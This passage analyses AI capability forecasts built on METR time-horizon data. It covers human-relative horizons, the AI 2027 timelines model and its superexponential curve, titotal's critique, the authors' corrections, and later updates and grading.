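The answer depends on when the trend began. Alexander counted from 2019, but if growth changed speed in 2024, the trend is only about two years old, and the same rule gives a 50% chance that it changes within another two. That change could be a slowdown or a further speed-up. The rule is more useful for checking confident claims in either direction than for forecasting, and Alexander thought that understanding the causes of growth was the best way to predict its end. Ge and colleagues likewise said that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough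 as large as reasoning arrives, which a curve cannot predict.

### Horizons measured against people

Another argument for superexponential growth uses a different measure. METR uses the same 50% success threshold however long the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, proposes instead measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a model could match them at every length without reaching 50% on the longest ones.

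The human-relative horizon is the point where the success curves of the model and the testers cross. If h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and h_p and β_p are those of the people, the odds of success are equal when (h/t)^β = (h_p/t)^(β_p), and therefore

ln t = (β·ln h − β_p·ln h_p) / (β − β_p).

The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137, but their success rate fell more slowly with task length. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones.

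By this measure, horizons up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The formula also gives a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, because its denominator shrinks as a model's slope approaches that of the testers, and the horizon becomes infinite when the two slopes are equal. In the post's comparison of exponential and hyperbolic fits by the Akaike criterion, the hyperbola receives 99% of the weight. For METR's own 50% horizon, the exponential receives 55%, which is only a slight preference. Both comparisons leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the results are sensitive to the choice of models.

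The results for Claude Opus 4.5 then showed how unstable the measure is. The table converts the slopes in the post to METR's β. The last column gives the values if the testers were better and completed 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's fitted curve.

| Model | β | 50% horizon | Relative to METR's testers | Relative to better testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.84 | 2.7 hours | 7.3 hours | 39 minutes |
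| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 | 4.8 hours | 844,000 years | 36 minutes |

METR's testers had a β of about 0.55, so the denominator for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.03. Its curve crosses theirs at a success rate of roughly 1 in 200,000. With better testers, the same model's horizon falls to 36 minutes and it ranks slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The post advises against taking the huge figure literally, but treats the jump as further support for a hyperbola. That inference is weak, because doing worse on short tasks can make a model's curve shallower, as can doing better on long ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable than its rivals on short tasks. The post also used METR's curves from before March 2026, which a mistaken penalty had made too shallow. With the same 50% horizon and the same testers, a β of 0.65 instead of 0.58 would reduce the 844,000 years to about two months.

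METR has played down its human success rates because it thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post acknowledges this weakness and calls for better data on human performance. Assuming higher human success rates changes its forecasts less than its horizons. Under the hyperbolic fit, models overtake METR's testers at every task length in September 2026, and overtake people who complete 80% of 16-hour tasks in April 2027. Extrapolating the models' slopes directly gives a date of about 2029, with wide error bounds.

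The objection to using a fixed 50% success rate as the standard for human-level work is sound, since no one has shown that people could reach it on month-long tasks of the same kind. But an infinite human-relative horizon would mean only that two fitted curves no longer cross. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical paper on runaway growth, similarly argues that METR's horizons are a poor measure of such growth because they could become infinite while other measures of intelligence stayed finite.

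## The timelines model behind AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, was also based on a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The scenario describes month by month how AI takes over coding at a fictional leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent over the rest of the year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained how they estimated the date of the takeover of coding. They worked with three professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

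The timelines model behind AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The forecast treats 2027 as a likely year for this, but Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

### From a horizon to a date

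The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from METR's 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's long-run estimate of 7 months and its estimate of 3.5 months for 2024 onward.

The forecasters then estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, timed by how long the best people take, but raised this to 10 years for tasks like METR's, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. These figures are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so 1.5 months is 250 hours and 10 years is 20,000 hours.

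Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes 10 doublings, and going to 20,000 hours takes 16.3. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 250 hours after 45 months, around the end of 2028, and 20,000 hours after 73 months, in 2031.

Lifland gave this constant doubling time a probability of 45%. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%.

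The simulation also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released, and sped up progress as AI began to help with AI research. It drew most of its inputs at random from the forecasters' intervals, calculated a date, and repeated this many times. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039.

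### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and r the ratio of each doubling's length to the one before, here 0.9. The time needed for n doublings is

T = T₀·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)).

Multiplying the sum in brackets by r and subtracting the result from the original sum cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves 1 − r^n. Therefore

T = T₀·(1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

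As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time, T₀/(1 − r), which is ten times T₀ if r is 0.9. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 45 months. The first ten doublings take 29.3 months, the next ten take 10.2, and all the rest take the remaining 5.5.

Solving the same equation for the horizon H after t months gives

H = H₀·(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and −6.58 is ln 2/ln 0.9. The bracket reaches zero after 45 months, whatever the value of H₀. Counted from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the beginning of 2029.

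The table shows how the starting and required horizons affect the waiting time, before the simulation's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months if each takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 15 minutes | 2.4 million hours (1,200 years) | 23.2 | 104 | 41.1 |
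| 15 seconds | 250 hours | 15.9 | 71 | 36.5 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 250 hours | 45.8 | 206 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |

On the superexponential curve, Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of 80, but this changes the date by less than eight months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the date by at most 15 months. The date depends mainly on the other two inputs. The horizon becomes infinite after 25 months if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and after 90 months if it takes 9.

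### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the name titotal, examined the simulation's code as well as the write-up. One of its main objections was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at nearly the same date whatever the starting time horizon. When a Reddit user ran the original code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035 because the runs with constant doubling times took much longer, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

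titotal accepted that a formula can be a useful approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down, but wanted strong evidence for choosing one with such odd behaviour. The 10% figure had little support, and the April simulation treated it as exact although it was one of the most influential inputs. Even the runs labelled exponential were superexponential in calendar time, because the simulation applied the research speed-up to all of them.

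The write-up gave several reasons for superexponential growth:

- **Shorter release delays.** Companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this suggests slower growth, because the older models were ready well before their release dates and the true gaps between models are therefore longer than they look.
- **Easier doublings at long horizons.** The authors thought that people need to learn less to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.
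- **The recent speed-up in METR's data.** Many curves can produce a speed-up, including a switch to a faster exponential or a temporary burst.
- **Infinite horizons.** A superhuman AI might be able to complete tasks of any length. Only this argument supports a curve that reaches infinity, and the write-up itself was unsure about it.

titotal also ran the simulation's equations backwards from 2025. The superexponential curve with median inputs missed METR's earlier horizons by a wide margin. The equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic research by only 3 to 30%.

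Fitting the superexponential formula properly to METR's data gave a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling taking 8.4% less time. A three-constant curve that bends upwards more gently fitted about equally well. By 2030, the first curve predicts an infinite time horizon and the second predicts one of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each defensible depending on which data points one trusts. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder will arrive range from 2026 to never.

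The AI 2027 website showed another curve, which no version of the simulation had produced. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the simulation used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later shared corrected versions with new models added and said the results seemed to support the forecast, though Kokotajlo called it "way too early" to tell. titotal objected that a good match with the curve was no evidence for the simulation, because the curve did not come from it.

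The second method, to which Lifland gave more weight, had a similar mismatch. It estimated when AI would score 1.5 on METR's RE-Bench problems, then added time for the remaining skills. The write-up fitted an S-curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling from the data instead, the curve showed AI scores already close to the ceiling. The simulation did not use the S-curve directly, because each forecaster entered their own range of dates.

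### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project published *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* in December 2025. The group had already paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was the model's implausible history of AI's help with research, which the group traced to a bug.

The simulation used a multiplier for how much AI speeds up algorithmic research, starting at 1.1 and reaching 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The faulty version also fell below 1 for past years, which would mean AI had slowed research down. titotal had seen from the results that the equation was wrong, but only Lifland knew the intended formula.

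Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. Lifland had already made other changes in May 2025, mostly at the suggestion of another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest, allowing for diminishing returns to research effort, delayed the median by 13 months. He also made the 10% figure uncertain and let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons instead of immediately. Together, these changes moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. This 27-month delay is large for a scenario set in 2027, but small compared with the forecast's original 80% interval of about 14 years.

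The authors apologized for the graph and found another bug in it. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to get 15% easier, but the code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical simulation run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors argued that they had understated their case, because new models would have looked better against a curve from an actual simulation run.

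Fixing the research bug made the superexponential runs match METR's past horizons much better and the exponential runs match them worse. The authors called this partly luck, because they had not checked the fit before publishing. They also thought a few noisy measurements should not constrain a forecast much. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a commentary on the dispute, similarly finds titotal's demand for a close match with past data too strict in places. But a forecast that gives past data little weight has to rely more on the conceptual arguments for the curve.

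The AI 2027 forecasters had a good answer to the 15-nanosecond test. They argued that each doubling time belongs to a particular horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. Going from 15 minutes back to 15 nanoseconds takes 35.8 doublings. Dividing 4.5 months by 0.9 once for each doubling gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the horizon would then take about 163 years to become infinite. The date is therefore sensitive to the starting horizon if the doubling time changes with it. This argument doesn't address measurement errors, which can change the estimated horizon without changing the estimated doubling time, and the required horizon still has only a weak effect on the date.

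### The case for superexponential growth

The authors now thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. They argued mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length could complete even those that take people centuries, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI arrived. Kwa and colleagues had made the same argument in METR's original paper.

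An infinite 80% time horizon requires the AI to succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task is. The AI Futures Project considered three ways a highly capable AI's success rate could change as tasks get longer: it could rise, fall but level off above 80%, or fall below 80% on extremely long tasks. The group thought either of the first two more likely than the last.

To see why, they imagined human coders working 100 times faster. If a coder has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and can recognize success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

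1 − (1 − p)^100

which exceeds 80% once p is above 1.6%. The sped-up coders would have an infinite 80% horizon if p never fell below that level. But independent attempts at a very long task may all fail for the same reason, and recognizing success may itself be hard.

They also argue that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes. Good planning helps with many different long projects, while a short task may depend on a particular piece of knowledge. Improving these skills should therefore lengthen horizons faster once tasks are long enough.

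Neither argument supports a constant 10%. Horizons could grow exponentially for years and speed up only shortly before they become infinite, although the authors considered such a late change unlikely. Lifland also estimated the relative difficulty of doublings without looking at what his answers would imply for the curve. He got a ratio of about 0.93 between successive doublings when he compared tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at a constant ratio of 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. Lifland acknowledged that the simple formula was probably too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better formula that was equally simple.

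The forecasters also defended making a forecast at all. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about the pace of AI, and they thought a flawed calculation combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. titotal preferred plans that would work under very different outcomes. The forecasters agreed, but said such plans should also allow for AI arriving soon. They added a disclaimer to the original forecast that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

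### The rebuilt forecast

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new version, the AI Futures Model. It makes the horizon depend on effective compute, the amount of training compute a developer would need to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed date. Effective compute therefore grows with better methods as well as more hardware. If it grows more slowly, so do horizons, and the date at which they become infinite is later. The simulation now starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its output with past data, and it no longer uses RE-Bench.

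The new version keeps the old formula, with a median ratio of 0.92 between successive doublings. It forecasts when AI will become an automated coder, meaning that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In its January 2026 statement of limits, METR warned that the forecast was highly sensitive to how superexponential growth would be, and that there was little data on this. Changing the ratio that sets this could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The simple formula, with the April 2025 inputs and no other adjustments, shows much of this sensitivity.

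| Ratio of each doubling to the one before | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 22 | 23 |

The ratio matters most when the required horizon is long. It is also hard to estimate because its effect builds up over many doublings, most of which have not happened yet.

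Three months after the release, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's newer task set, which showed faster recent growth. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence, citing improvements to both the forecast and the evidence behind it.

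### How the authors graded 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was on schedule and 0.5 that it was half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. If progress continued at that rate, the scenario's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

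The overall figure depends partly on how the authors combined the 15 predictions. Seven concerned computing power, so they averaged within categories first. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 0.75. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but the best score on a widely used coding benchmark reached only 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. AI's help with research was also behind schedule. The AI Futures Project said this was mainly because a METR experiment had led the authors to lower their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

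Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure compares the results with a typical run of the April 2025 simulation, chosen from those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The lower figure uses the curve published by mistake. The simulation run is the better test of the simulation, but readers in 2025 had seen only the published curve. A score of 1.04 does not confirm the median forecast, because the comparison uses only runs that matched the scenario's early date.

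This score also cannot show that growth was superexponential. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months reaches 60 minutes after nine months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 65 minutes. The two curves first differ by a factor of two, METR's usual error for a single model, 19 months after the start, in November 2026. At METR's long-run doubling time of 7.5 months for the 80% horizon, the horizon would have reached only 34 minutes after nine months. The grading is therefore modest evidence that the faster recent rate continued through 2025.

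Even that rate depends on the starting date. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on 7 August 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February. The AI Futures Project also calculated the doubling time from 1 April, when the forecast began, and got about four months. But it used an interval of 3.2 months, and 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months. With the correct interval, the doubling time is 5.3 months.

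Later results should be more informative. For the end of 2026, the typical run from the April 2025 simulation predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours). A run of the newer forecast, adjusted by hand to follow the scenario's dates, predicts about a working year, 17 times as long. The shorter horizon is already four times as long as the longest task in METR's January 2026 set, so checking either prediction requires longer tasks.
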